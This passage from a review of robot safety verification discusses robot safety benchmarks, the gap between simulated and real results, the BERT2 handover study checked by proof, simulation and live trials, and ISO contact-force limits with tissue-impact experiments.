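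After training, the four models tested completed between 7.5% and 29.8% of tasks safely. The models broke a rule in between 6% and 21% of their successful runs. The researchers used the same monitor to select the training demonstrations and to score the results. This is a sensible way to teach the rules, but any hazard missing from the rules is also missing from both the training and the test.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety scores to two existing benchmarks that mainly measured task success. The checks included whether the robot used excessive contact force, pushed a nearby object more than 5 millimetres, or tilted what it was carrying by more than 15 degrees. Fifteen models completed over 90% of the tabletop tasks on average, but each broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of its runs. In the kitchen tasks, each model broke a rule in 38% to 56% of its successful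 runs. The model with the highest success rate in the kitchen, 81.9%, ranked sixth of nine for safety.

In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every model broke a rule. The models may have broken the rule unnecessarily, or the task may be impossible without breaking it. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from their scores. As in the zoo turnstile example, someone has to decide whether the requirement is right.

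These results are good evidence that a high success rate doesn't make a robot safe, but they measure danger to people only indirectly. Fan and colleagues used scenes without people. They took their force limit of 200 newtons from ISO's document on contact between robots and people, and applied it to contact with objects such as furniture. *HARP-Bench* (2026) does include people, who give the robot cues, help with its task, interrupt it or are simply present. Across its 37 simulated tasks, models with higher success rates were also not consistently safer.

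### How closely simulated results match real ones

Researchers can test a simulator by running the same controllers in simulation and on a real robot. They often report the correlation between the two sets of results, which is close to 1 when plotting one set against the other gives nearly a straight, rising line. The correlation can be high even when the results differ. If three controllers succeed in 30%, 50% and 70% of simulated runs but 10%, 30% and 50% of real ones, the correlation is 1, although the simulated success rates are all 20 percentage points too high.

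Comparisons with real robots show that simulation can overestimate or underestimate a controller's performance. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), which used a low-cost robot arm, every controller did better in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In 57 of the 67 cases where the simulated and real runs of a test disagreed, the robot succeeded in simulation and failed in reality. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below real ones in five of six comparisons. The correlations between simulated and real success were 0.98 and 0.99 on its two tasks, but each was based on only three controllers.

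Agreement between simulation and reality also depends on the task. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated and real success rates on general tasks, but 0.74 when three tasks that require precision are included. This difference matters for work near people, where an error of a few centimetres can cause a robot to hit someone's hand.

These figures all measure task success, but Peng and colleagues also compared safety. They tested three trained models in simulation and on a real arm in two kinds of task, retrieving an object from clutter and opening a drawer, under normal and altered conditions. Each of the 12 comparisons used 30 simulated and 30 real runs. Simulated results predicted real ones well for success (correlation 0.91) and safe success (0.88), but hardly at all for the rate of safety violations (0.09).

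Twelve comparisons are too few to be sure how weak the relationship is. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. For success, the range is about 0.7 to 0.98, so the simulator seems to predict success better than violations. The researchers matched the real scenes only approximately. Also, a human operator judged the real runs while a program judged the simulated ones, so some of the disagreement may come from the scoring. Still, the same kinds of accident occurred in both settings. For instance, one model knocked an object over before opening the drawer both in simulation and on the real arm.

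Scoring real runs automatically would remove one of these differences, but models that interpret images are not yet good enough. Wang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, asked three such models to judge from video whether a robot was clear of its surroundings, about to touch something or already touching it. The best model scored 56% on a measure that penalises both missed and false detections, and a human expert scored 74% on the same clips. So even a careful operator may misjudge some contacts, whereas a program inside a simulation can read the exact positions.

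### What a simulator inherits from its authors

A simulated robot can fail only in ways that the simulated physics allows. In *SO-101 Bench*, one model put an object into a bin in all nine simulated runs but in only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily pushed it out of place.

Contact forces are particularly hard to simulate. Fan and colleagues warn that their simulator calculates contact only once per time step, which smooths out short, sharp impacts. In their tabletop tests, the force typically exceeded the limit for only one control step. The benchmark's measurements are therefore among its least reliable for the collision forces that could do the most damage, and engineers need a physical instrument to measure those forces.

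Test designers also decide what happens after a collision. Pham, Luong and colleagues (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, studied simulated robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. In most such tests, a robot that hits an obstacle slides along it and keeps going, so it can collide repeatedly and still score a success by reaching its goal. When the researchers made collisions block the robot's forward movement, the consequences of collisions became much easier to see. They also added a program that intervenes before a likely collision. Under the blocking rule, this program cut the number of steps with a collision by 62% to 98% and raised the success rate by 7 to 29 percentage points.

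Simulated sensors can work better than real ones. The first BERT2 study treated sensors as perfect, so it couldn't show what the robot would do if it wrongly detected a hand on the object. The 2020 factory simulation included the delay before the scanner and light curtain stopped the robot, which was essential for finding two of the three flaws it found. But if a simulated scanner looks up the worker's position, no search will reveal that a real scanner can't see legs behind a bench. Engineers have to add blocked views, missed detections and false readings on purpose, so the simulation can include only the faults they have thought of.

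Simulation can also miss hazards when its model of people is too simple. The worker in the 2020 study was 1.78 metres tall and walked at 1.6 metres per second, so the search could not find a hazard that affected only someone running. The researchers did not simulate individual arm movements, but cautiously treated the worker as able to touch anything within reach. In 2021 they varied the walking speed but not the path, and they acknowledge that this could hide real hazards. *HRIBench* (2026) uses a motion-generating model to produce more varied human movement, but warns against treating the benchmark as a real-world safety evaluation, because simulated people can't fully reproduce the variability and ambiguity of real behaviour.

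Mistakes in the physics are easier to find than missing human behaviour. *SO-101 Bench* identified the problem with the bin because the real robot failed at a task it had completed in simulation, and the two bins could then be compared. Finding a missing human behaviour in the same way would require a real person to behave like that near a real robot, and nobody would ask a volunteer to try the dangerous behaviours.

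## One handover task checked by proof, simulation and live trial

Proof, simulation and live trials are easiest to compare when they are applied to the same task. Webster and colleagues used all three to check a task in which BERT2, the two-armed robot torso from the coverage-driven tests, handed a table leg to a person. They released a preprint in 2016 and published the study in a journal in 2019.

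The researchers call their approach corroborative verification and validation. Engineers check the same requirement with several methods and compare the results. If the results disagree, the engineers find and correct the error, then repeat the checks. The error may be in a model of the robot or the person, in how the requirement was translated for one of the tools, or in a tool itself.

### The handover and its requirements

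The handover follows the same steps as in those earlier tests. The object is a leg for a table that the robot and the person are assembling together, and the person should look at it and pull gently on it. BERT2's three yes-or-no checks work like this:

- Gaze: a motion-tracking system measures the position and angle of the person's head, which gives an approximate idea of whether they are looking at the leg.
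- Pressure: changes in the position of the robot's fingers indicate whether the person is taking the weight.
- Location: the motion-tracking system measures whether the person's hand is on the leg.

If the three checks do not all succeed within a time limit, the robot should keep hold of the leg and end the handover.

The researchers set two alternative targets for the success rate. A hypothetical factory would need at least 95% of handovers to succeed, while 60% would be enough for a research laboratory to show that the system works most of the time. They wrote seven other requirements, drawing on ISO's robot standards. One is that the robot must not hand over the object if the person isn't ready.

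They started with the success rate because a percentage can show differences between models that a pass or fail result would hide. They also limited the study to a "typical use case", in which the person is familiar with the robot and trying to complete the handover.

### Three methods, three success rates

The formal model described the person, the robot, its sensors and a clock in about 300 lines of code for PRISM, the probabilistic model checker. The modelled person always looked, pulled and placed their hand correctly. The researchers had no measurements of the sensors' accuracy, so they assumed that each one was correct 95% of the time. PRISM calculated that more than 99.999% of handovers would succeed, which met both targets.

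In early simulation runs, the leg sometimes slipped out of the robot's grip, which the researchers had not considered when they wrote the formal model. Their automatic check would also have missed these slips, because it began only once the sensors indicated that the person was ready. They rewrote the check to begin when the robot grasped the leg. Of 100 simulated handovers, 80 succeeded.

The formal model and the simulation gave different results for the factory target, mainly because the leg never slipped in the formal model but slipped in 20% of the simulated runs. To measure how often it slipped in practice, the researchers had the real robot pick up and carry the leg 100 times. The robot dropped it 3 times, so the slip rate had been too low in the formal model and too high in the simulator.

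In the live trials, ten volunteers each attempted ten handovers after some practice, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The researchers used video and sensor recordings to find the cause of each of the 12 failures:

- In seven, the pressure check missed the volunteer's pull, which was gentler than in other handovers.
- In three, the location check failed because the motion-tracking system briefly lost the leg and reported it somewhere else.
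- In two, the leg slipped from the robot's grip.

### Correcting the two models

The researchers used these results to adjust the simulator. They gave it more realistic weights, materials and joint limits, and made the simulated tracking system misplace the leg in 3.1% of its readings. They couldn't recover exactly how hard the volunteers had pulled, so they lowered the minimum simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error, until the pressure check failed about as often as it had in the trials. In 500 new runs, 439 handovers (87.8%) succeeded.

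One of the 500 simulated runs failed for a new reason, an error in the software that plans the arm's movements. An error that affects one handover in 500 has only about an 18% chance of appearing in 100 live trials, so the larger number of simulated runs gave a better chance of finding it.

The formal model took longer to correct. The researchers first replaced their guesses about the sensors with measured failure rates. They excluded the two handovers in which the leg slipped. In the remaining 98, the pressure check had failed 7 times and the location check 3 times. With these rates, PRISM still calculated a success rate above 99.999%.

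The modelled robot could repeat its sensor readings until its 100-second limit, and the model treated each round of readings as an independent chance of success. If each sensor is right 95% of the time, as originally guessed, all three are right together in about 86% of rounds (0.95³). Six rounds in a row would all fail less than once in 100,000 attempts, so a robot that keeps trying almost always succeeds.

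The measured rates, however, described whole handovers. A person who pulls too gently during one reading will probably pull too gently during the next, so extra readings help much less than the model assumed. The researchers changed the model so that each sensor gave only one answer per handover. They then added the slipping leg and the planning error, and the success rate fell at each step:

| Version of the formal model | Success rate |
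|---|---|
| Guessed sensor rates, repeated readings | 99.9995% |
| Measured sensor rates, repeated readings | 99.9995% |
| Measured sensor rates, one answer per handover | 90.0% |
| Slipping leg added | 88.2% |
| Planning error added | 88.0% |

The final figure is the product of four success rates, for the pressure check, the location check, the grip and the planning software:

(91/98) × (95/98) × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

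The corrected model met the 60% target but missed the 95% target, which the original model had appeared to meet. PRISM had calculated correctly every time, but the researchers had described the gripper and sensors incorrectly.

### The safety requirements

Webster and colleagues also checked their other requirements with each method, but did not try to reconcile the results. These are the results for six of the seven. The figures for simulation and live trials are the number of passes out of the number of runs that tested the requirement:

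| Requirement | Formal model | 500 simulated runs | 100 live trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not hand over the object if the person is not ready | Probability 1 | 53 of 53 | Never tested |
| Hand over the object if the person is ready | Probability 0.88 | 446 of 446 | 88 of 98 |
| Reach a decision within a time limit | Probability 1 | 499 of 500 | 93 of 93 |
| Do not close the hand when the person is too close | Not modelled | 500 of 500 | 25 of 25 |
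| Start at restricted speed | Not modelled | 437 of 500 | 78 of 98 |
| Keep the hand below 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | Not modelled | Never tested | 90 of 90 |

The live trials did not test the rule against handing over the object too early, because every volunteer was ready every time. The rule was proved and was never broken in simulation, which makes it look like the best supported of the six. But in the model used for the proof, the person was always ready by the time the robot checked, so the robot had no opportunity to break the rule.

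The final model also assumed that the sensors never report someone as ready who isn't. The researchers had first guessed that each sensor would make this mistake 5% of the time. They changed the figure to zero because no such mistake had occurred in the trials, although they acknowledge elsewhere that the trials could not measure it. If the first guess was about right, the robot would let go about one time in 20 when a person had a hand on the leg and was looking at it but had not yet taken its weight.

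In simulation, the automatic check treated "the human is ready" as "sensors OK", just as a check might treat "person present" as "sensor reports person". The simulated person followed the procedure in all 500 runs, so the 53 passes seem to come from runs in which the sensors failed to recognise that the person was ready. These passes are evidence that the control code follows its sensor readings, but they don't test what the robot does when a person isn't ready.

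The same definition explains why the robot always handed the object to a ready person in simulation but failed to do so in ten live trials. In the trials, the researchers judged by observation whether the volunteer was ready, so a sensor error counted as a failure. They acknowledge that the simulated check would need to change to cover sensor errors.

The definition of the time limit also varied between tools. In the formal model, the robot had to let go within 2 seconds of all three sensors giving the right reading. This definition ignores how long the sensors take, as well as the planning error, which the simulation counted as a failure.

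The robot broke the restricted-speed rule in 20 of 98 live trials, which is the most worrying result for safety. (The paper's text gives 78 violations in one place, but its table shows that 78 is the number of passes.) The robot sometimes moved too fast as it reset, presumably depending on its starting pose. The researchers recommended a speed limit during resets to avoid dangerous collisions. The formal model could not have revealed this fault because it contained no speeds or distances. The success rate doesn't reflect it either, because a robot can move too fast at the start and still hand over the leg.

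The clean results in the live trials also call for some caution. A robot that passes 25 tests out of 25 could still have a true failure rate as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. The speed and distance checks relied on the robot's own sensing systems, and the researchers recommend independent measurements for real safety work.

### Calibration is not independent validation

Webster and colleagues report an average success rate of "87.9% ± 0.1%" across the three methods. The 0.1 measures how closely the three figures match, and it is much smaller than the uncertainty about BERT2's true success rate.

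The match is less impressive given how it came about. In *Calibration, validation, and sensitivity analysis*, Trucano, Swiler and colleagues (2006) distinguish calibration, which adjusts a model's parameters to fit experimental data as closely as possible, from validation, which compares the model with experimental data to judge how well it can predict. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), validation has to use data that were not already used for calibration.

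The BERT2 researchers took failure rates from the 100 live trials, put them into both the formal model and the simulation, and compared the resulting success rates with those same trials rather than with separate data. This made a close match almost inevitable for the formal model. If only 70 handovers had succeeded, the same procedure would probably have produced a success rate of about 70% with all three methods.

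The simulator's results could more easily have differed from the live results, because its failures came from simulated physics as well as from rates that the researchers had entered. But even a perfect simulator would typically differ from 100 live trials by two or three percentage points by chance, so the 0.2-point difference was partly luck. The researchers acknowledge that the match overstates the simulator's accuracy, since the rates of individual kinds of failure matched less well.

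They also accept that the trials alone would have given a similar success rate, but argue that the agreement makes the trial results more likely to be correct. The agreement does help a little, because if the models had still given 95% after these corrections, the gap would have suggested that they were missing some cause of failure. But agreement with past trials is weak evidence about how the next 100 handovers will go, especially with different people.

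The disagreements were much more useful because they led the researchers to the slipping leg and the mistaken treatment of repeated readings. An engineer who had used only the formal model would have approved the robot for the factory.

If the methods still disagree after several rounds of correction, the researchers suggest using the lowest figure. For example, if three methods give 92%, 98% and 93%, all three support the claim that the system is at least 92% reliable. This is sensible if at least one method is not too optimistic, but it would fail if every model left out the same problem.

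New trials would have been the best test of the corrected models, but they take time and money. *Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (2026) notes that physical data are often too scarce to divide between calibration and validation. It also explains that using the same data for both undermines the usual statistical tests, because errors in the fitted parameters carry over into the comparison.

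The researchers could still have fitted a formal model to the results from five of their ten volunteers and tested it on the other five. The first five in the published table completed 43 of 50 handovers, and the other five completed 45. A model fitted to the first group would have predicted a success rate of about 86%, compared with the second group's actual rate of 90%. This would have been a weak test with so few trials, but the model could have failed it.

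Another option is to test the model on quantities that nobody used to fit it. *Model Calibration and Validation From A Statistical Inference Perspective* (2023) describes this practice in traffic modelling, where researchers fit a model to one set of measurements and then check its predictions of other quantities, possibly from the same data. The paper warns that this check alone does not show that a model predicts well.

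The BERT2 results contain two comparisons of this kind, and the simulator does poorly in both. The simulated robot broke the restricted-speed rule in 12.6% of runs, while the real robot broke it in 20.4% of trials. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 25. The researchers describe the two results as consistent, and the simulator did at least reproduce the fault. It did worse on distance, because the robot and the person never came within 10 centimetres of each other in 500 simulated runs but did so in at least 90 of the 100 live trials. For collision risk, this difference matters more than the agreement on success rate.

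### How much the 88% figure can support

The live trials are the strongest evidence about the success rate, but 100 handovers leave considerable uncertainty. Webster and colleagues mention the modified Wald method as a way to calculate it. In its simplest form, the method adds two successes and two failures to the results, which gives 90 successes in 104 trials, or 86.5%. The 95% interval is then

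0.865 ± 1.96 × √(0.865 × 0.135 / 104)

or about 80% to 93%. The research target of 60% is far below this range, and the factory target of 95% is just above it. If the true success rate were 95%, a set of 100 trials would contain 12 or more failures only about once in 230 sets.

These calculations treat all 100 handovers as independent, but each volunteer took part in ten of them. One volunteer had 4 of the 12 failures, and four volunteers had none. Treating each volunteer's score as a single observation gives a rough interval of 78% to 98%, which no longer excludes 95%. BERT2 missed the factory target in these trials, but the evidence that it would also do so with other people is weaker than the first interval suggests.

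The volunteers were also unusual in that eight of the ten worked in or studied robotics: four postdoctoral researchers, three postgraduate students and one entrepreneur. The two with no experience of robotics completed 16 of their 20 handovers, compared with 72 of 80 for the others. The researchers found no significant effect of experience, but with only two inexperienced volunteers they could have detected only a very large one. The volunteer with four failures was a postdoctoral roboticist.

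Each volunteer had clear instructions and practised until they had completed three handovers in a row. The researchers left the practice runs out of the 88% because they were studying people who already knew the robot. According to the published counts, the volunteers needed 48 practice runs, of which between 7 and 18 must have failed. The success rate during practice was therefore between 63% and 85%, which may be a better guide to how well a new worker would do at first. All the volunteers confirmed that they had no physical disability that would affect the task, so the trials provide no evidence about people who, for example, can't pull firmly on the leg.

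### Later uses of the approach

Two of the BERT2 researchers, Kerstin Eder and Tony Pipe, later worked on a plan to use the approach for automated vehicles. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022) points out that the BERT2 study treated results as corroborating each other if they were consistent. The philosopher Karl Popper used the word more strictly, for a claim that survives an attempt to prove it false. The paper proposes to investigate how engineers could meet this stricter standard, for instance by running simulations at the limits of the assumptions behind a proof.

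A test of this kind would have suited BERT2. The researchers could have asked volunteers to look away, or to hold the object without taking its weight, and recorded whether the robot let go. A light foam object would have removed most of the danger from a drop. They could also have measured how often the sensors wrongly report that someone is ready, a rate they set to zero in the formal model.

In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to five small robots that moved items around a mock cloakroom. The robots had to stay out of an area in front of a fire exit. The researchers built formal models from simulation data and then ran five live trials of 200 seconds each. An external camera system tracked the robots, so errors in the robots' sensors could not affect the measurements.

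All the methods showed that the robots broke the rule. But a robot was in the forbidden area for an average of 73 seconds in the live trials, compared with 46 seconds in the more realistic of two simulations. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for 44 seconds in the live trials and 11 seconds in the simulation. The researchers attribute such differences to the robots' random movements and to small inaccuracies that accumulated in the simulation.

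This comparison is better evidence of a simulator's accuracy than BERT2's matching success rates, because the researchers did not first fit the simulation to the live trials' results. The simulation correctly predicted that the robots would break the rule, but considerably underestimated how long they would do so. The agreement between the formal models and the simulations is weaker evidence, because the formal models were built from the simulations' output.

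Translating requirements gave "ready" two meanings in the BERT2 study, and other researchers have worked on this translation problem. *Plenty to FRET About* describes how two researchers translated 146 requirements for a dressing robot into a precise notation. An expert on the dressing task and an expert on the notation reviewed every translation. The researchers spent about 10 hours with the dressing expert on requirements that were ambiguous or incomplete.

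One resulting requirement is that the robot must immediately detect a possible collision with the user with a probability of at least 0.9. Unlike the simulated check for BERT2, this wording separates what is happening from what the robot detects. The original requirement specified only "a high level of accuracy", and the expert chose 0.9 based on experience of laboratory experiments. Somebody still has to decide whether a robot that misses up to one possible collision in ten is safe enough to dress people.

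## Laboratory measurements of contact force and injury

Engineers verify a robot's contact force by comparing it with a limit that others have set. SARA shield's tests did this, as did Fan and colleagues' simulated tasks, which used a 200-newton limit. If the limit is too high, a robot can pass every test and still hurt people. The evidence for the limits comes from experiments on volunteers and animal tissue.

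### Pain as the basis for the limits

ISO/TS 15066 (2016) gives a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace these limits to a University of Mainz study and to earlier recommendations from Germany's accident insurers. In the Mainz study, researchers pressed a probe slowly against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which each person first felt pain.

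The limits therefore mark the onset of pain. The reasoning is that pain normally begins before injury, so a contact too gentle to hurt should also be too gentle to cause injury.

The Mainz researchers pressed slowly, but a collision begins with a brief impact. ISO calls a contact of less than half a second transient and a longer one quasi-static, or sustained. People tolerate more force for a short time, so ISO doubles the sustained limit for transient contact with most of the body, but does not raise it for the skull, forehead or face. For the hand and the chest, the limits are 140 newtons for sustained contact and 280 for transient contact.

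In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) call most of the limits preliminary because they rest on unverified data from a literature survey. This presumably refers to the insurers' figures, since the Mainz researchers tested volunteers. Behrens and colleagues themselves tested impact and pinching on 112 people, using blunt and semi-sharp surfaces.

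Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, also pressed on 29 parts of the body in 40 healthy male volunteers and measured their thresholds for pain onset and maximum bearable pain. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports impact tests on 37 people, using two body locations and two contact surfaces. Its 75th-percentile pain thresholds differed considerably from those of earlier studies, which had used other contact conditions. If a limit were set at the 75th percentile, three in four people would feel pain before the contact force reached it.

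### The two-body contact formula

Engineers can use a simple model in ISO's document to work out how fast a robot may move without exceeding a force limit. In the model, the robot and the body part are two masses that collide with a spring between them. The spring represents the flesh and has stiffness *k*.

The force peaks when the spring is most compressed, which is the moment when both masses are moving at the same speed. By then the spring has absorbed the energy ½*μv*², where *v* is the speed at which the two met and *μ* combines their masses:

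1/*μ* = 1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ

A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores the energy *F*²/(2*k*). Setting the two energies equal gives

*F* = *v*√(*kμ*)

ISO's derivation assumes that the robot and the person do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that the formula doesn't need this assumption, because any bounce happens after the force has peaked.

The masses are effective masses, meaning each body's inertia at the point of contact. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but ISO assigns it 2 kilograms because part of the upper arm moves with it. ISO assigns a thigh 75 kilograms, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person can't pull the leg away.

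Suppose that a large robot arm has an effective mass of 100 kilograms and touches someone's chest at 0.25 metres per second. ISO's model gives the chest a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre. (SARA shield's energy limit for the chest agrees with this stiffness, since 280² / (2 × 25,000) is 1.57 joules, which rounds to the 1.6 in its table.) If the person is free to move, *μ* is 28.6 kilograms and

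*F* = 0.25 × √(25,000 × 28.6) ≈ 211 newtons

This is below the transient limit of 280. If the person has their back against a wall, the chest can't move away. The model then treats its mass as infinite, so *μ* rises to the robot's full 100 kilograms and

*F* = 0.25 × √(25,000 × 100) ≈ 395 newtons

The same robot at the same speed now exceeds the limit by about 40% and would have to slow to 0.18 metres per second to comply. But the formula covers only the first peak in force. If the robot keeps pushing, the lower sustained limit applies, and the force depends on the motors and on how soon the robot stops.

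The speed in this example comes from the 2024 final draft of ISO 10218-2, the standard for installing industrial robots. According to Thumm and colleagues, the draft includes a reduced-speed mode that treats any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. They object that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits at that speed, as in this example, where the chest is clamped.

### A short contact with a trapped hand

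Many robots that work near people pull back as soon as they detect a collision. If such a robot squeezes a hand against a table, the hand can't move away, but the contact may last only a fraction of a second. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that ISO/TS 15066 classifies this case inconsistently. A definition early in the document makes the contact quasi-static because the hand is trapped. A later definition also requires the force to last, which would exclude such a brief contact.

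Two engineers could both claim to follow the ISO document yet calculate very different permitted speeds for a UR10e, a common robot arm. An engineer who treats the contact as transient and uses ISO's mass for a free hand, 0.6 kilograms, can calculate a limit of 1.25 metres per second. An engineer who keeps the same force limit but treats the hand as immovable gets 0.28 metres per second.

Zanella and colleagues make a related criticism of how ISO handles sustained contact. ISO lowers the force limit but keeps the same collision model, so the calculation still allows a trapped body part to recoil. They propose treating the body part's mass as infinite wherever clamping is possible, and they find that ISO's method may understate the risk in these cases, especially for the neck, arms and hands.

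### Measuring the force

To measure contact force, a tester fixes an instrument where the body part would be and drives the robot into it. The instrument's force sensor sits behind a spring and damper chosen to imitate the body part's stiffness. It records how the force changes over time, and software compares the early peak with the transient limit and the later force with the sustained limit. A separate film or sensor sheet on the contact surface measures pressure. Because the instrument doesn't move away, it represents a trapped body part. Measuring free contact requires an instrument that can recoil, such as a pendulum.

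Kirschner and colleagues used an instrument of this kind to test the formula on four commercial robots. They calculated speeds for contact with a trapped hand, using the 280-newton limit, and measured the actual force at two distances from each robot's base:

| Robot | Effective mass by ISO's rule | Test speed | Force closer to the base | Force further out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR10e | 10.9 kg | 0.28 m/s | 316 N | 230 N |
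| Franka Emika | 5.5 kg | 0.40 m/s | 289 N | 228 N |
| KUKA LWR iiwa 14 | 6.8 kg | 0.36 m/s | 368 N | 279 N |
| Techman TM5 | 11.4 kg | 0.28 m/s | 427 N | 292 N |

At these rounded speeds, the formula predicts about 255 newtons for every robot, which is below the limit of 280, so an engineer relying on it would have approved them all. Five of the eight measurements exceeded the limit, the highest by about half.

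The researchers reached the opposite conclusion about contact with the back, reporting that the formula mostly overestimates the force. This looks mistaken. In the trapped case they compared their measurements with the 420-newton limit for the back, but the speeds in their table were calculated for the hand. At those speeds the formula predicts only about 175 newtons, and seven of the eight measured forces were higher.

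The table also shows why a test procedure has to specify details such as the point of contact. Moving that point by 20 centimetres changed the Techman's force by 135 newtons, so a tester who chose the outer position would have judged the robot much safer. COVR, a European research project, developed step-by-step validation procedures to make such tests more consistent. *Validating Safety in Human–Robot Collaboration* presents some of them. The project organised them by safety skill (something a robot must be able to do to reduce a risk, such as limiting contact force), so the same procedure can serve a factory arm and a rehabilitation robot. ISO/PAS 5672, a specification published in 2023, sets out methods for measuring force and pressure in contacts between people and robots. These documents help different testers get the same measurement from the same robot, but a consistent measurement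 does not establish that the force is low enough to protect someone.

Measurement is also slow. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 50 minutes to find a permissible speed for one position and one body part. They estimate that three positions and two body parts would take more than five hours, and a change to the workcell can mean repeating the measurements. They suggest measuring each robot model once at many speeds and positions, and publishing the results as a map. An integrator could then start near the permissible speed and confirm it with a few tests.

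A soft cover on the robot lowers the calculated force because it acts as a second spring in series with the flesh. If a cover has a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a hand has 75, their combined stiffness is 18.75, a quarter of the hand's own. The formula then predicts half the force at the same speed, at least until the cover is fully compressed. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compares calculated speeds with speeds that measurements showed to be within the limits. For robots with a protective skin, a formula that accounted for the skin was more accurate overall than ISO's original.

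### The robot's effective mass

ISO's rule calculates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of its load. This gives one figure for the whole workspace, but the effective mass depends on the arm's pose and the direction of the push, just as a door feels heavier when pushed near the hinge than near the handle.

Thumm and colleagues cite earlier work by Kirschner's group as showing that the rule for estimating the robot's mass is incorrect. Zanella and colleagues explain that the rule can overestimate the mass, which makes the robot work more slowly than it needs to, or underestimate it, which makes the permitted speed too high. For the Franka arm, the rule was usually cautious. Depending on the body part, the speed it permitted for free contact was 56% to 90% of the average speed permitted when the mass was calculated for each pose.

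A more accurate mass does not necessarily give a better prediction of force, however. In the tests on four robots, only the Franka had a model detailed enough to calculate the mass properly. Using the calculated mass of 2.9 kilograms instead of ISO's 5.5 raised the permitted speed for a trapped hand from 0.40 to 0.55 metres per second. The measured forces rose to 413 and 347 newtons, well above the limit, so correcting only the mass would have made this robot more dangerous. ISO's cruder estimate had been too high, which had partly hidden other errors in the formula. Kirschner and colleagues point out that the real force also depends on how quickly the robot detects the contact and brakes, which the formula leaves out.

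### Edges and points

The Mainz study used a blunt probe on its volunteers. Robots also carry screwdrivers, circuit boards and sheet metal, which researchers cannot press into volunteers until the skin breaks. *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues, 2024) used pig claws and chicken drumsticks in place of human hands. The researchers dropped weights of 0.5 to 8 kilograms onto them at 0.2 to 2.0 metres per second, 351 times on claws and 117 times on drumsticks. The weights ended in a wedge, a pointed corner or a sheet of metal 1.5 millimetres thick.

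With the pointed corner, the force in impacts that cut the skin averaged 496 newtons for pig claws and 78 for chicken. The claw forces varied so widely (±391 newtons) that some cuts probably happened below the 280 newtons that ISO permits for brief contact with a hand. For chicken, the average was below 100 newtons with all three shapes.

Neither pig nor chicken tissue closely matches human tissue. Pig skin is 1 to 6 millimetres thick, compared with about 2.3 millimetres on the back of a human hand, and heat treatment at slaughter toughens it. Chicken skin is thinner than human skin, and chicken bones are hollow and break too easily. The human values for cuts may lie between those for pig and chicken, but this has not been tested on human tissue. The claws were a better model of human bone. They broke at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 newtons, and most human fingers in an earlier study of car windows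 broke at 1,011 to 2,129 newtons.

These cuts show that a force reading below 280 newtons does not ensure safety when a robot is holding something sharp. They do not prove that a robot that follows ISO's 2016 document will injure someone, because the document covers blunt contact and advises users to avoid sharp contact.

Kirschner and colleagues argue that robots could still use sharp tools if they moved slowly enough near places where a hand could get trapped. They drove a screwdriver into pig claws at 0.1 metres per second and a circuit board at 0.2. The screwdriver struck bone 16 times and the board 13 times, leaving dents but no open wounds. With so few contacts, the true rate of wounds could be as high as 17% for the screwdriver and 21% for the board, at 95% confidence.

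### How much more a free hand can take

Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, repeated the work for hands that can recoil. They hung parts of pig feet on one pendulum and struck them with another, which had the mass of a light robot arm, between 3 and 9 kilograms. Of 720 impacts, 333 cut the skin and 19 caused deeper injuries. These are the shares of impacts that cut the skin when the struck pendulum had the effective mass of a whole arm, 6.4 kilograms:

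| Shape | Up to 0.5 m/s | Up to 1 m/s | Up to 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 0% | 8.3% | 31.8% |
| Pointed corner | 16.7% | 31.7% | 62.7% |
| Metal sheet | 0% | 6.3% | 39.6% |

The researchers describe the probability of injury below 0.5 metres per second as low. This is fair for the wedge and the sheet, but the corner cut the skin in one impact out of six.

Thumm and colleagues cite this study for the claim that serious skin injuries need impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher in free contact than in clamped contact. Kirschner and colleagues themselves write only that the masses and speeds that caused injury were "more than double" those in the clamped tests. They also advise against comparing the forces, because the two studies used different sensors. SARA shield's energy limits for the hand, which Thumm and colleagues drew from the same experiments, allow a robot of a given mass to strike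 a free hand about 3 times as fast as a clamped one with a sheet, 4 times as fast with a corner and 6 times as fast with a wedge. A free hand clearly tolerates faster impacts, but designers should not count on a factor of 20.

In both studies the metal hit the skin squarely. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, carried out 1,080 further impacts in which the metal struck at an angle and slid along the surface. Open or deeper injuries occurred in 11% of impacts at 45 degrees and 19% at 70 degrees (90 degrees is square on). Sliding contacts needed more than twice as much energy as square ones to cause injury, so tests with square impacts are the cautious choice for free hands.

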